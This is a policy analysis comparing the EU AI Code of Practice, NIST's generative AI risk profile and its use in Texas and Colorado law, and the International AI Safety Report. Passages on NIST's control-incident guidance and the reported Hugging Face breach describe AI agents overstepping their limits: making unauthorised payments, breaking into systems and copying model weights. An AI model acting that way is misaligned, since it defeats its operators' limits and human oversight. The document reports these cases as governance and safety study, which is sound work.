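The politicians also warned that, if tests were voluntary, AI providers who "adopt more extreme political positions" could distort European elections, Fortune reported. The fear is reasonable, but it is a weaker objection to the list than the one about discrimination, because assessing the risk of large-scale manipulation was still mandatory.

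### The drafters' reply

In a note in the third draft, the drafters said they had focused the list on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They agreed that some of the risks they had moved were serious, but thought them "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". *Civil society's urgent warning* reports and disputes another explanation, which was that these risks arise more clearly in finished products than in models, so the companies building the products should deal with them.

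The Act's wording supports the point about high-impact capabilities. CDT answers that, according to Recital 110, systemic risks also increase with a model's reach, and that the most advanced models will spread existing biases much further simply because so many products use them. This is a good reason to worry about discrimination, but the definition still includes the condition about high-impact capabilities.

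CDT also gives a more promising answer, citing research in which larger language models understood African-American English better than smaller ones did but were more prejudiced against people who used it. If this kind of bias grows with capability, it could meet the condition. Hacker and colleagues rely on similar evidence about implicit bias. But the dialect research dates from early 2024 and tested models that are now old, so somebody would need to run similar tests on current ones. A company that starts by assuming that discrimination isn't specific to advanced capabilities has little reason to run them.

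The drafters' earlier decision also weakens their reply. In December 2024 they had already listed specificity to high-impact capabilities among their considerations, and they still put discrimination on the mandatory list. The Act's definition did not change between December and March, so it can't have forced a different conclusion. They may have decided to apply the definition more strictly, which is a legitimate choice, but they didn't explain in the note why their earlier judgement had been wrong.

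The argument about finished products is stronger for some harms than for others. Whether a biased answer does harm depends heavily on how it is used, and a developer may not know that a customer plans to use its model to sort job applications. The drafters get some support from Hugging Face, which disliked the first draft for different reasons. The company warned that developers might handle well-evidenced risks badly if they looked at the model without its context.

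However, the company building the product may be unable to fix the problem. CDT notes that the third draft had developers record how they looked for biases in their training data, but did not require them to share this with the companies using their models. The Act's rules for high-risk systems cover only risks that a company can reasonably reduce through the design of its own system or by providing technical information, so they may not help if the bias is in the underlying model.

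Many products aren't in the high-risk category. If a letting agency's chatbot steered people with foreign names towards flats in cheaper areas, EU discrimination law would apply to the agency, but the chatbot might well fall outside the Act's high-risk uses. The agency would probably have no duty under the Act to test it for bias beforehand, and no practical way to retrain the model if it found a problem.

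The drafters also mentioned three other EU laws, and CDT answered each:

| Law | What it covers | CDT's objection |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation | Use of personal data | Regulators decide case by case whether it applies to a particular AI model, and much is left to developers' own judgement |
| Digital Services Act | Risks from very large online platforms and search engines | It applies only above 45 million monthly EU users, and only if the developer also runs such a service |
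| Digital Markets Act | Conduct of designated "gatekeeper" companies | Not every developer is a gatekeeper, and the law requires no assessment of fundamental rights |

The drafters' case is most plausible for privacy, because data protection law does apply to the personal data that developers collect for training. CDT is right about the two platform laws, which were not written for companies that only develop models. Neither law would help with the letting agency. The signatories of the open letter also point out that the Act requires developers to assess all systemic risks, even those that somebody else must also assess. So if discrimination is a systemic risk, other laws could justify assessing it less thoroughly, but not leaving it out.

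Some critics suspected other motives. Benifei told Fortune that the political climate may have contributed to the changes. *Civil society's urgent warning* expressed fear that the chairs were under great pressure to shorten the Code so that more companies would sign. It quoted an explainer in which the chairs said they aimed to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. It objected that all but one of those frameworks made no meaningful attempt to deal with human rights or child sexual abuse material. Tech Policy Press reported that someone at a workshop for civil society had spoken of reducing the requirements so that Europe wouldn't miss out on AI innovation. These accounts show that ease of compliance was one of the drafters' aims, alongside fidelity to the Act, but they don't prove that pressure from companies led the drafters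 to demote discrimination.

### What changed in the final version

The drafters made some concessions to their critics between March and July 2025. They opened the appendix with five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and presented the four specified risks as based on these types. They added capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" as a source of risk, and disregard for fundamental rights as a tendency that companies have to consider. They also made risk tiers the normal method for every systemic risk that a company identifies, not only the mandatory ones.

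Most importantly, signatories now have to draw on the examples, so a company that never considered discrimination would be breaking its commitment. Describing the text as "entirely voluntary" was already an exaggeration in March, and it would be wrong for the final version.

Companies still have less work to do, though, because only the four specified risks go onto a company's list automatically. A company can decide that discrimination isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and stop before doing any model evaluations, which is much less than the second draft would have required. The critics won a duty to consider fundamental rights, but didn't restore the full assessment of discrimination.

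Benifei nevertheless welcomed the result, as did Michael McNamara, with whom he co-chairs the Parliament's working group on the Act. CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* reports that they acknowledged that lobbying and geopolitics had shaped the drafting, but thought the Code balanced the concerns of industry and civil society, including on fundamental rights. They urged all providers to sign it in full.

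### The opposite complaint from industry

Some companies thought the Code added to the Act. When Meta refused to sign in July 2025, its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act's scope. CCIA Europe, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, had earlier criticised the third draft's external risk assessments as burdensome.

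They have a point, because the safety chapter includes independent evaluators, forecasts of when a model will reach a new risk tier, and a particular division of responsibility among executives, none of which Article 55 mentions.

One answer to Meta is that signing is voluntary, but this is only a partial answer. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as the default way to demonstrate compliance, and a company that doesn't sign doesn't know in advance what else will satisfy the Commission.

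Article 55 is so broad that somebody has to work out what it means in practice. "Assess and mitigate" could mean a weekend of testing or a year of it. Article 56 says codes of practice should identify the type and nature of systemic risks and cover the procedures for managing them, so a list of risks and a process for dealing with them are well within the Code's purpose. Recital 114 mentions risk-management policies, accountability processes, monitoring after release and, "as appropriate", independent external testing. Recitals can't create duties by themselves, but this one makes it hard to argue that the Code's drafters invented these ideas.

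The drafters also removed or softened several requirements after complaints of this kind. In the third draft, they:

- limited publication of companies' frameworks and Model Reports to cases where it was necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, "to better align with the AI Act";
- dropped a requirement to document how many people and businesses use a model, because the Act doesn't contain one;
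- stopped requiring risk tiers on a scale that would be comparable across companies;
- replaced re-evaluation every six months with more flexible triggers;
- allowed companies to turn down outside evaluators who wouldn't protect trade secrets.

CDT saw the change to publication as another step backwards because it made secrecy the default. The final Code restored some of the pressure on companies by including a six-monthly update, with exceptions, for reports on the most capable models. But the drafters were evidently willing to cut what they couldn't tie to the Act, and Meta's objection would have been stronger against the second draft than against the final Code, which Meta refused to sign.

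The AI Office raised a different problem with the list in a note to the second draft. It suggested that the list might belong in its guidelines instead of the Code, because systemic risk has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that don't sign the Code. The drafters kept the list in the Code, where only signatories commit to it.

The complaints from industry and civil society conflict less than they seem to, because Meta objected to how much work the Code would require of companies, while CDT objected to which risks that work would have to cover. Removing discrimination from the mandatory list spared companies one assessment, but they still have to arrange outside evaluations, make forecasts and write reports for the four remaining risks.

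## Suggested actions: NIST's twelve generative AI risks

Signatories of the EU Code had less to do once discrimination came off the mandatory list. NIST's generative AI profile has included harmful bias among its twelve risks since July 2024, but this doesn't oblige any company to test for it, because the "suggested actions" NIST attaches to its risks are voluntary. The profile does have a little legal force, because a Texas state law refers to it by name.

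### The twelve risks and their actions

The profile contains 212 suggested actions. The table shows how many of them NIST links to each risk. Many actions have several risk tags, so the numbers add up to more than 212.

| Risk | What it covers | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN Information or Capabilities | Easier access to information or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 31 |
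| Confabulation | False statements that a model presents confidently | 18 |
| Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Threats, incitement, hate speech, and encouragement of self-harm or crime | 31 |
| Data Privacy | Leaks and unauthorised use of personal data | 29 |
| Environmental Impacts | Damage from heavy use of computing power | 4 |
| Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Discrimination, worse performance for some groups, and overly uniform output | 57 |
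| Human-AI Configuration | Over-reliance on AI, unjustified aversion to it, or emotional entanglement with it | 58 |
| Information Integrity | Misinformation, and easier disinformation campaigns | 73 |
| Information Security | Easier cyberattacks, and attacks on AI systems themselves | 51 |
| Intellectual Property | Copying of protected works, and exposure of trade secrets | 28 |
| Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Child sexual abuse material, and intimate images of adults without their consent | 14 |
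| Value Chain and Component Integration | Data, models and software from suppliers that nobody has properly checked | 36 |

The counts are a poor guide to how serious NIST thought each risk was. Information Integrity has the most actions largely because content provenance was one of the four subjects NIST's public working group covered. Knowing where a picture came from helps people spot a fake, so NIST put many provenance actions under this risk. Environmental Impacts has only four actions, including estimating a model's energy and water use and checking whether carbon offsets work.

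NIST arranged the actions under the four functions of its general AI Risk Management Framework:

- **Govern** (58 actions): policies, responsibilities and dealings with suppliers.
- **Map** (39): working out what a system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong.
- **Measure** (72): testing the system and tracking its risks.
- **Manage** (43): responding to the risks, if necessary by switching the system off.

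Each function has numbered subcategories, and the profile covers only some of them. Action MS-2.5-003, for example, is the third action under subcategory 2.5 of the measure function. It recommends checking the sources and citations in a model's output, and its risk tag is Confabulation. NIST also lists the kinds of work each subcategory concerns, such as development or procurement, and warns that not every action is relevant to everyone.

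The tags aren't very reliable. A company that looked up only the Confabulation actions would miss the one on fact-checking a model's output, which is tagged Information Integrity. The subcategory on privacy risk has three actions, including adversarial tests for leaks of personal data, and none of them is tagged Data Privacy. One action is tagged "Civil Rights violations", which isn't one of the twelve risks. Companies would do better to read all the tables than to search them by risk.

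### Following confabulation through the profile

Language models produce text by predicting likely words, which often gives true statements but sometimes gives false ones in the same confident tone. In one of NIST's examples, a model summarises a patient's records incorrectly, which leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

Suppose a hospital wants to use such a model. Four of the actions for Confabulation would take it from the decision to launch through to everyday use:

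1. Set minimum thresholds for performance and make them part of the decision on whether to launch (GV-1.3-002).
2. Check the sources and citations in the model's output, both before launch and afterwards (MS-2.5-003).
3. Monitor the system in use, and evaluate whether the monitoring works (MG-4.1-002).
4. Record reported errors, near misses and harm (MG-4.3-002).

This is sensible advice, but it leaves the difficult decisions to the hospital. NIST sets no threshold, and the hospital could accept one false statement in a hundred summaries or only one in ten thousand. None of the map actions has the Confabulation tag, so the hospital gets no specific help in working out where false statements would do the most harm. If it launches the model despite poor results, the profile doesn't make it answer to a regulator.

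Some of the actions for Information Security are closer to what the EU Code requires. NIST recommends that companies plan tests for offensive cyber capabilities before they develop highly capable models, and plan how to halt development or deployment if a system poses an unacceptable risk. A signatory of the Code has to do similar things and justify its decisions to the AI Office, while a company using the NIST profile can skip the actions without explanation.

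### The evidence rule

NIST covered risks with an "existing empirical evidence base" and left out speculative ones. It defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad it would be, and it's hard to estimate the likelihood of something that has never happened. This choice also suits the profile's readers, such as a hospital choosing software to summarise records, which would have little use for a chapter on models that copy themselves.

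NIST didn't apply the rule very strictly. It included CBRN risks while citing research that found language models gave "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries" to someone planning a biological attack. It also acknowledged that AI tools of the time lacked some of the capabilities it described. NIST may have meant only that researchers had studied a risk, whatever they found. In that case, a risk's inclusion would depend on how much research existed rather than how close the danger was.

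Loss of control is not one of the twelve risks, and NIST mentions "autonomous agents" once, in a long list of security threats. The closest it comes is a handful of actions on deactivating systems, including protocols to ensure that people can deactivate a system (GV-1.7-001) and criteria for when they should (MG-2.4-004). These actions mostly cover who decides, who needs to know and what happens to the data afterwards. NIST assumes that a system will shut down when someone switches it off, whereas the Code's loss-of-control risk includes cases where it doesn't.

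By late 2026 NIST was treating part of this risk as real. In October it published voluntary advice with two other US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is about AI agents that don't act as their operators intended or authorised. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's new name for AI in general. NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program* page attributes the change to an executive order of 29 September 2026.)

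The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's limits on the task or means of human oversight. An agent might make an unauthorised payment, contact outsiders, or break into another company's computers. The incident counts even if it harms nobody outside the company. The agencies don't count cases where an attacker hijacks an agent with hidden instructions, because somebody told the agent what to do.

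The definition comes with ten practices, ranging from preparation to informing the government. Companies should give agents only the access they need, restrict their network connections, and be able to stop them quickly. They should expect agents to find and exploit security weaknesses frequently, and watch for ways an agent could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). This advice would fit easily into the tables of the 2024 profile, but none of the profile's twelve risks covers it.

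If NIST applied the evidence rule today, it would put a control risk on the list. The AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about loss-of-control incidents would also have sounded speculative in 2024. But a control incident is less than a full loss of control. If an agent ignores its limits and the operator notices and shuts it down, people have kept control in the sense that matters most. NIST could add the risk of agents exceeding their authority and still leave out permanent loss of control, which nobody has observed.

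The larger problem with the rule is timing, because someone has to update the list when new evidence arrives. NIST promised in the profile that future revisions would add risks as evidence for them emerged, but more than two years later it hasn't added any. Even a prompt update may come too late if the harm is hard to reverse.

### Suggestions, standards and legal duties

It's easy to confuse NIST's suggestions with standards, because NIST also works on standards, and to confuse either with law.

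| Kind of text | Example | What happens if a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested action | NIST's advice to check the sources in a model's output | Nothing, as far as the profile is concerned |
| Standard | ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation | The company can't claim to meet the standard, and some customers may go elsewhere |
| Legal duty | Texas's ban on deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully | The state can sue for a penalty |

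The NIST profile is much looser than a standard, which has requirements that an auditor can check a company against. Organisations decide which actions apply to them, and many of the actions are to "establish", "document" or "evaluate" something, with no measure of how much is enough.

Voluntary advice can still have legal consequences. Legislators can refer to it in a statute, as they have in Texas. Customers can write it into contracts, and a court can use it to judge whether a company was careful.

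### Texas: a defence for companies that follow the profile

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the Texas Legislature's codified text. It covers companies that do business in Texas, have users there, or develop or deploy AI there. Most of its prohibitions depend on intent. For example, a company may not deploy AI with the intent to encourage people to harm themselves or commit crimes, or to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. A discriminatory effect alone is not enough to prove intent.

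Only the state's attorney general can sue over these rules, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. After that, a court can impose a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it couldn't. A continuing violation costs $2,000 to $40,000 a day. If the court finds a violation and the attorney general recommends further action, a state agency that licenses the company can also suspend or revoke the licence and impose a penalty of up to $100,000.

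The NIST profile comes into one of the defences. A company isn't liable if it discovers the violation through:

- feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes there is a violation;
- testing, including adversarial testing;
- following guidelines from state agencies; or
- an internal review, provided that the company "substantially complies" with the latest version of the NIST profile or another recognised risk management framework.

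A recruitment firm's internal review might find that a manager deliberately set up its software to reject applicants over 50. The firm would then have a defence if it substantially complied with the profile. Otherwise, the discovery might not protect it, and the firm would have to fix the problem within the 60 days or rely on another defence.

The profile is therefore useful in Texas but never necessary. A firm that finds the problem by testing its software has a defence even if it has never used the profile, and a firm that relies on an internal review can use another recognised framework. Because most of the prohibitions concern deliberate wrongdoing, few well-run companies should need the defence.

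It's also unclear what substantial compliance means for a document full of suggestions. It could mean that a company should go through the twelve risks and take reasonable action on the relevant ones. That is more plausible than requiring most of the 212 actions, since NIST tells organisations that some won't apply to them. The categories would then have some legal effect, because a company that ignored confabulation might weaken its defence against a discrimination claim, even though the Act doesn't prohibit confabulation. A court could also read the term much more loosely and accept any serious programme based on the profile.

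Because Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, NIST has some unintended influence over it. If NIST added loss of control to the profile, or removed bias from it, the conditions for the defence would change without a vote in the Texas legislature. A company might then have to revise its programme to be sure of keeping the defence, but it still wouldn't have a duty to follow the profile.

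### Colorado: a stronger link that never took effect

Colorado's original AI Act would have given NIST's work a larger role. It required companies that used AI for important decisions about people to take reasonable care. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that companies could show this care by maintaining a risk management programme consistent with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Goodwin refers to the general framework of 2023, which doesn't contain the profile's twelve risks. LawFuel describes the programmes as mandatory and says they could follow either the NIST framework or ISO 42001. Unlike in Texas, companies would thus have needed a programme even if nobody accused them of anything.

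The Act never took effect. The legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026, and the governor, Jared Polis, set up a working group in October 2025 to find a replacement. Legislators adopted the group's proposal almost word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it.

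The new law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and loans. It focuses on transparency, documentation and consumers' rights. It drops the duty of reasonable care, the annual impact assessments and the compulsory risk management programmes, so companies no longer need NIST's framework to show that they took reasonable care.

Shook, Hardy & Bacon welcomed the removal of "vague standards", while EPIC, a privacy campaign group, regretted the loss of important safety and testing requirements in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Both have a point. "Reasonable care" is vague, and the reference to NIST was presumably meant to make it more definite. But NIST's framework leaves so much to each organisation that two companies could follow it and still do very different amounts of work.

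### Contracts, courts and regulators

Even without a statute, a contract can make voluntary text binding. If a customer's contract requires a supplier to follow the NIST profile, the supplier has a legal duty to that customer, and breaching it could be expensive. Government agencies are customers too, and according to Schlenoff, in *Keynote for ANSI Innovation Summit*, NIST plans guidance to help federal agencies use its AI Risk Management Framework when they carry out instructions from the White House budget office. But this guidance concerns agencies' own use of the general framework, so it wouldn't by itself add the twelve risks to anyone's contract.

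Companies that sell compliance tools have made the profile easier to adopt. Secure Controls Framework's *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) maps the profile's contents to a private catalogue of security and compliance controls. A company that already uses the catalogue can see which of its measures correspond to NIST's advice. This may lead the company to change its practices, but it may also let the company claim to follow the profile without doing anything new.

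Courts and regulators might treat the profile as a measure of what a careful company does. *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says a newer NIST document on AI and cybersecurity could become a "de facto benchmark" for regulators, federal agencies and people who sue companies. If a hospital's record summaries harmed a patient, the patient's lawyer could ask why the hospital hadn't followed published government advice to check them. The hospital could answer that the advice was voluntary, and the court would have to decide how much weight to give it.

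But regulators don't have to use NIST's categories. The OCC, which supervises national banks in the US, has a framework for bank examiners with 16 components of its own (OCC, 2026). These are things a bank should manage, such as governance, privacy, cybersecurity and testing, rather than types of harm. A bank preparing for an inspection would naturally start with the examiners' list.

### The profile since 2025

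The revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 removed the instruction to write the profile but did not withdraw the profile. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework.

NIST hasn't finished that revision. Its March 2026 briefing, *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), still listed the task, and a notice on the online edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) describes a new version as in progress. In spring 2026, NIST's publication record still listed the profile as published. The programme page that NIST updated on 30 September mentions no new version of either document. As of December 2026, NIST has neither revised nor withdrawn the profile, and the July 2024 text is the one that counts in Texas.

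The Action Plan's instruction applies to the general framework, but the effect could be large if NIST extended it to the profile. Misinformation is part of the definition of Information Integrity, carbon emissions appear under Environmental Impacts, and much of Harmful Bias or Homogenization concerns the treatment of women, minorities and other groups. Of the 212 actions, 118 have at least one of these three tags.

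NIST probably wouldn't have to delete all 118 actions. Many of those for Information Integrity involve tracing where content came from, and NIST could justify them as protection against fraud without mentioning misinformation. It could also keep a test for unequal performance and describe it as a test of reliability. But a company that uses the list to decide what to look for might stop looking for bias if the bias heading disappeared, even if a few of the tests remained elsewhere in the tables.

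### Newer NIST documents

NIST's newer documents on AI risks are organized differently. The NIST, NSA and CISA practices on control incidents draw on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and computer security incident response guidance. Many of these practices are tagged, as the suggested actions are, but the tags refer to parts of the Cybersecurity Framework instead of the twelve risks.

NIST also has a preliminary draft of a profile on AI and cybersecurity. Crowell & Moring describe it as adding AI priorities to the Cybersecurity Framework without replacing any existing framework. The NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible for the profile, now calls it the *Cyber SI Profile* and held a series of online working sessions on it in 2026.

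NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (November 2026) announces a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI agents and other systems, open for comment until 18 December. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It gives security teams far more detail than the profile's single heading "Information Security", but it doesn't cover confabulation or copyright.

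NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces the other, a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". "Misuse" and "malfunction" resemble headings that NIST took from the interim International AI Safety Report in 2024, but they are ordinary words, so the resemblance does not prove a connection. Unintended actions are the kind of risk that the 2024 profile left out.

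The newer documents are structured differently because their subject is different. The twelve risks ranged from hate speech to carbon emissions, while most of the newer work is about security and agents that exceed their instructions. People who manage those problems already know the Cybersecurity Framework, so it makes sense for NIST to build on it. None of the newer documents covers the risks outside security, such as confabulation and intellectual property, in as much detail as the generative AI profile did.

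The list could still reappear in a planned profile on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. NIST published a concept note for the profile on 7 April 2026. Like the 2024 profile, it will be a profile of the AI Risk Management Framework, so NIST will again have to decide which risks to include and what evidence to require for each.

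## Emerging risks: the International AI Safety Report's categories

The International AI Safety Report has sorted risks into the same three groups since its interim edition of May 2024, but the February 2026 edition cut the number of risks in those groups from 13 to eight. Bias, privacy, copyright and the environment were among the topics that lost their sections. The narrower scope was meant to complement broader assessments, including one by a new United Nations panel. The panel has since covered most of the topics that lost sections, but it has written little about copyright.

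### The three groups in three editions

In the *International AI Safety Report*, malicious use means deliberately using AI to do harm. Malfunctions are failures of the AI itself, from false statements to loss of control, and systemic risks come from widespread use of AI. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) listed 13 risks, and the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 also listed 13. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list eight.

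| Group | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
| Malicious use | Disinformation and manipulation of public opinion | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation |
| Malicious use | Cyber offence | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks |
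| Malicious use | Dual-use science | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Product functionality | Reliability | Reliability |
| Malfunctions | Bias and underrepresentation | Bias | No section |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Systemic | Labour market | Labour market | Labour market |
| Systemic | Global AI divide | Global divide in AI research and development | No section |
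| Systemic | Market concentration and single points of failure | Market concentration and single points of failure | No section |
| Systemic | Environment | Environment | No section |
| Systemic | Privacy | Privacy | No section |
| Systemic | Copyright | Copyright | No section |
| Systemic | No section | No section | Human autonomy |

Most changes between the first two editions were to wording. For example, "dual-use science", meaning research with both peaceful and harmful uses, became the more specific "biological and chemical attacks".

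The 2026 report mainly cut the material on systemic risks. Going by the page numbers in the contents lists, these took up about 39 of the 87 pages on individual risks in 2025, and 12 of 51 in 2026. Malicious use had 26 pages in both years. The environment had the longest section of any risk in 2025, at about 11 pages.

Human autonomy is the only new heading. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. They also report that tens of millions of people use AI companion apps, and that a small share of these users show signs of growing loneliness and less social contact.

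The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report no longer has sections on bias and the global AI divide, but it still mentions related facts as background on capabilities and adoption. It notes that AI does worse in languages that are rare in its training data, and that adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Each risk section includes an update since the last edition, the main challenges for policymakers, and gaps in the evidence that researchers could fill. Without a section on bias, an official who wants to know what has changed on the topic since 2025 no longer has a place in the report to look it up.

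### Why the writers narrowed the list

Bengio and colleagues now focus on "emerging risks", which they define as "risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities". They cite the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which governments singled out frontier risks such as misuse, loss of control and cyberattacks. They also argue that a careful review is most useful where scientific understanding is weakest, and they want to complement broader assessments such as the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Bengio adds in his foreword that the change followed "extensive consultation", but he doesn't say who asked for it.

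The stated reasons for narrowing the report don't fully explain why some risks were dropped and others kept. There is still a good case for a narrower report, because a team that has to cover virology, copyright law and power stations every year will probably do some of them badly.

The Bletchley Declaration could support either choice, since the governments that signed it also recognised concerns about human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. The same summit led to the report's earlier editions, which covered both kinds of risk.

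The argument from uncertainty fits the labour market, where economists disagree about whether new jobs will make up for the lost ones. It fits AI-generated media less well, since that topic kept its section even though Bengio and colleagues say there is now robust evidence of harm from such media. By the same argument, the environment should have stayed, since the UN panel lists it among the subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, partly because there is no standard way to measure AI's effects.

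The frontier doesn't divide the risks cleanly either. A companion app presumably doesn't need the newest model to make its users dependent on it, while the largest models need enormous amounts of electricity. The writers could reply that the harm from electricity use comes from the amount of computing, not from what the models can do. That distinction is fair, but it would be hard to apply to companion apps.

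The drafters of the EU Code of Practice had made a similar change in March 2025, when they took discrimination off the mandatory list to focus on risks specific to the most advanced models. The 2026 report was then in its planning phase, which ran from February to July 2025. Bengio and his special adviser for that phase, Daniel Privitera, worked on both documents, so they could easily have brought the idea from the Code to the report. But Bengio and colleagues don't mention the Code as a reason. Governments had already distinguished frontier risks from broader ones at Bletchley, and both groups may have started from that distinction.

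The UN panel is the most practical of the reasons, but the General Assembly established it only in August 2025, after the planning phase had ended. A photo caption in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* dates the panel's first meeting to 3 March 2026, after the second edition had come out. For about five months, the report referred readers to a panel that had published no assessment.

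*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a 2025 critique, objected to the previous edition. The criticism in its title applies more strongly to the new edition, which dropped several of the least technical sections, such as those on copyright and market concentration. Readers may also take the list as a ranking, because Bengio calls the report "the most rigorous assessment" available and its title still refers to AI safety in general. A busy minister could easily conclude that the experts no longer worry much about bias, although they don't say so.

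### Does the UN panel cover what the report dropped?

The UN panel has 40 members from all regions. Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. On 1 July 2026 the panel released a preliminary report, Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). The UN (2026) describes the report as an evidence base for global policy ahead of a first comprehensive report in 2027.

The panel didn't adopt the three groups. According to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, it organised its findings into seven domains:

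- AI science, advances and trajectories;
- applications in science, health, education and agriculture;
- economic implications;
- security, systems and environmental implications;
- human rights, information and democracy;
- culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety;
- management, governance and reliability.

These are areas of policy rather than causes of harm, and they also include benefits, such as earlier detection of breast cancer. The table shows how the panel treats the six topics that no longer have their own sections.

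| Topic | What the UN panel covers | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Discrimination against women, children and racial minorities; poor performance in most languages | Detailed on languages, brief on discrimination |
| Global divide | Unequal access to computing power, talent and influence over AI | Detailed |
| Market concentration | Dominant suppliers of chips, cloud services and models; political power | Detailed |
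| Environment | Energy, water, emissions, minerals and electronic waste | Brief |
| Privacy | Surveillance, mass data collection, and intimate details shared with companion apps | Moderate |
| Copyright | Two passing mentions | Almost none |

The panel covers inequality between countries best. It reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China 15%, and that 118 countries take no part in major discussions of AI governance. It also reports that in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

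On market concentration, the panel names steps in the supply chain where one company has at least 80% of the world market, such as AI chip design. It focuses more on high prices and political power than on single points of failure, which the old heading paired with market concentration.

The panel covers the environment in less depth. It names the harms and says they fall disproportionately on poorer countries, but it doesn't estimate their size. On copyright, it mentions that legal clarity about training data would help attract investment and asks how copyright law will adapt to AI, but it offers almost nothing to a novelist who thinks a company trained a model on her books without permission.

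So the panel covers five of the six topics to some extent. It also covers much of what Bengio and colleagues kept, including cyberattacks, manipulation, jobs and loss of control. The two therefore overlap more than the 2026 edition suggests.

The panel's first single-topic paper was about loss of control rather than one of the missing topics. The announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), concerns the breach of Hugging Face's systems by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Bengio said that three conditions for losing control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

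Seven months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had written that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose loss-of-control risks. The difference is partly one of definition. In their report, loss of control means that AI operates outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". The UN panel uses the term for a situation in which humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, which is close to the EU Code's definition. People stopped the agents in the Hugging Face incident, so it wasn't a loss of control under the first definition. It comes much closer to meeting the second, although the panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control.

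Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the UN panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train the models, and warns that governments will carry this omission into their policies. The criticism fits the definition better than it fits the panel's discussion of bias, where the omission would be a serious flaw because bias depends heavily on what developers train on and test for. In that discussion, the panel blames discrimination on "poorly designed or tested AI systems" and points out that private companies make many of the decisions about training data and safeguards.

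The panel plans further papers on subjects including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance measures. The subjects it names don't include bias, privacy or copyright. Its next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027. The panel still won't cover military uses of AI, because the General Assembly limited it to civilian matters.

### What a report without recommendations can do

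Governments can nominate advisers to the International AI Safety Report without accepting any of its findings. The advisers give technical feedback only, and the writers have full discretion over the content. This probably makes it easier for countries that disagree about policy to take part. China nominated an adviser for the 2026 edition. The United States nominated someone from its Department of Commerce in 2025 but isn't on the 2026 list, a significant absence because many leading developers are American.

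Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, used to represent a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He argues that scientific panels lose authority unless they balance credibility with political legitimacy. The UN panel has a better claim to legitimacy among countries that had no part in the Bletchley process. The International AI Safety Report has had more time to gather evidence, and over 100 experts contributed to its latest edition.

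The report is most directly useful as a source of facts for officials who can't read thousands of papers. It can also influence what they discuss. Each edition came out shortly before an international AI summit, first in Seoul, then Paris, then India. The report describes the challenges policymakers face on each risk without telling them what to do.

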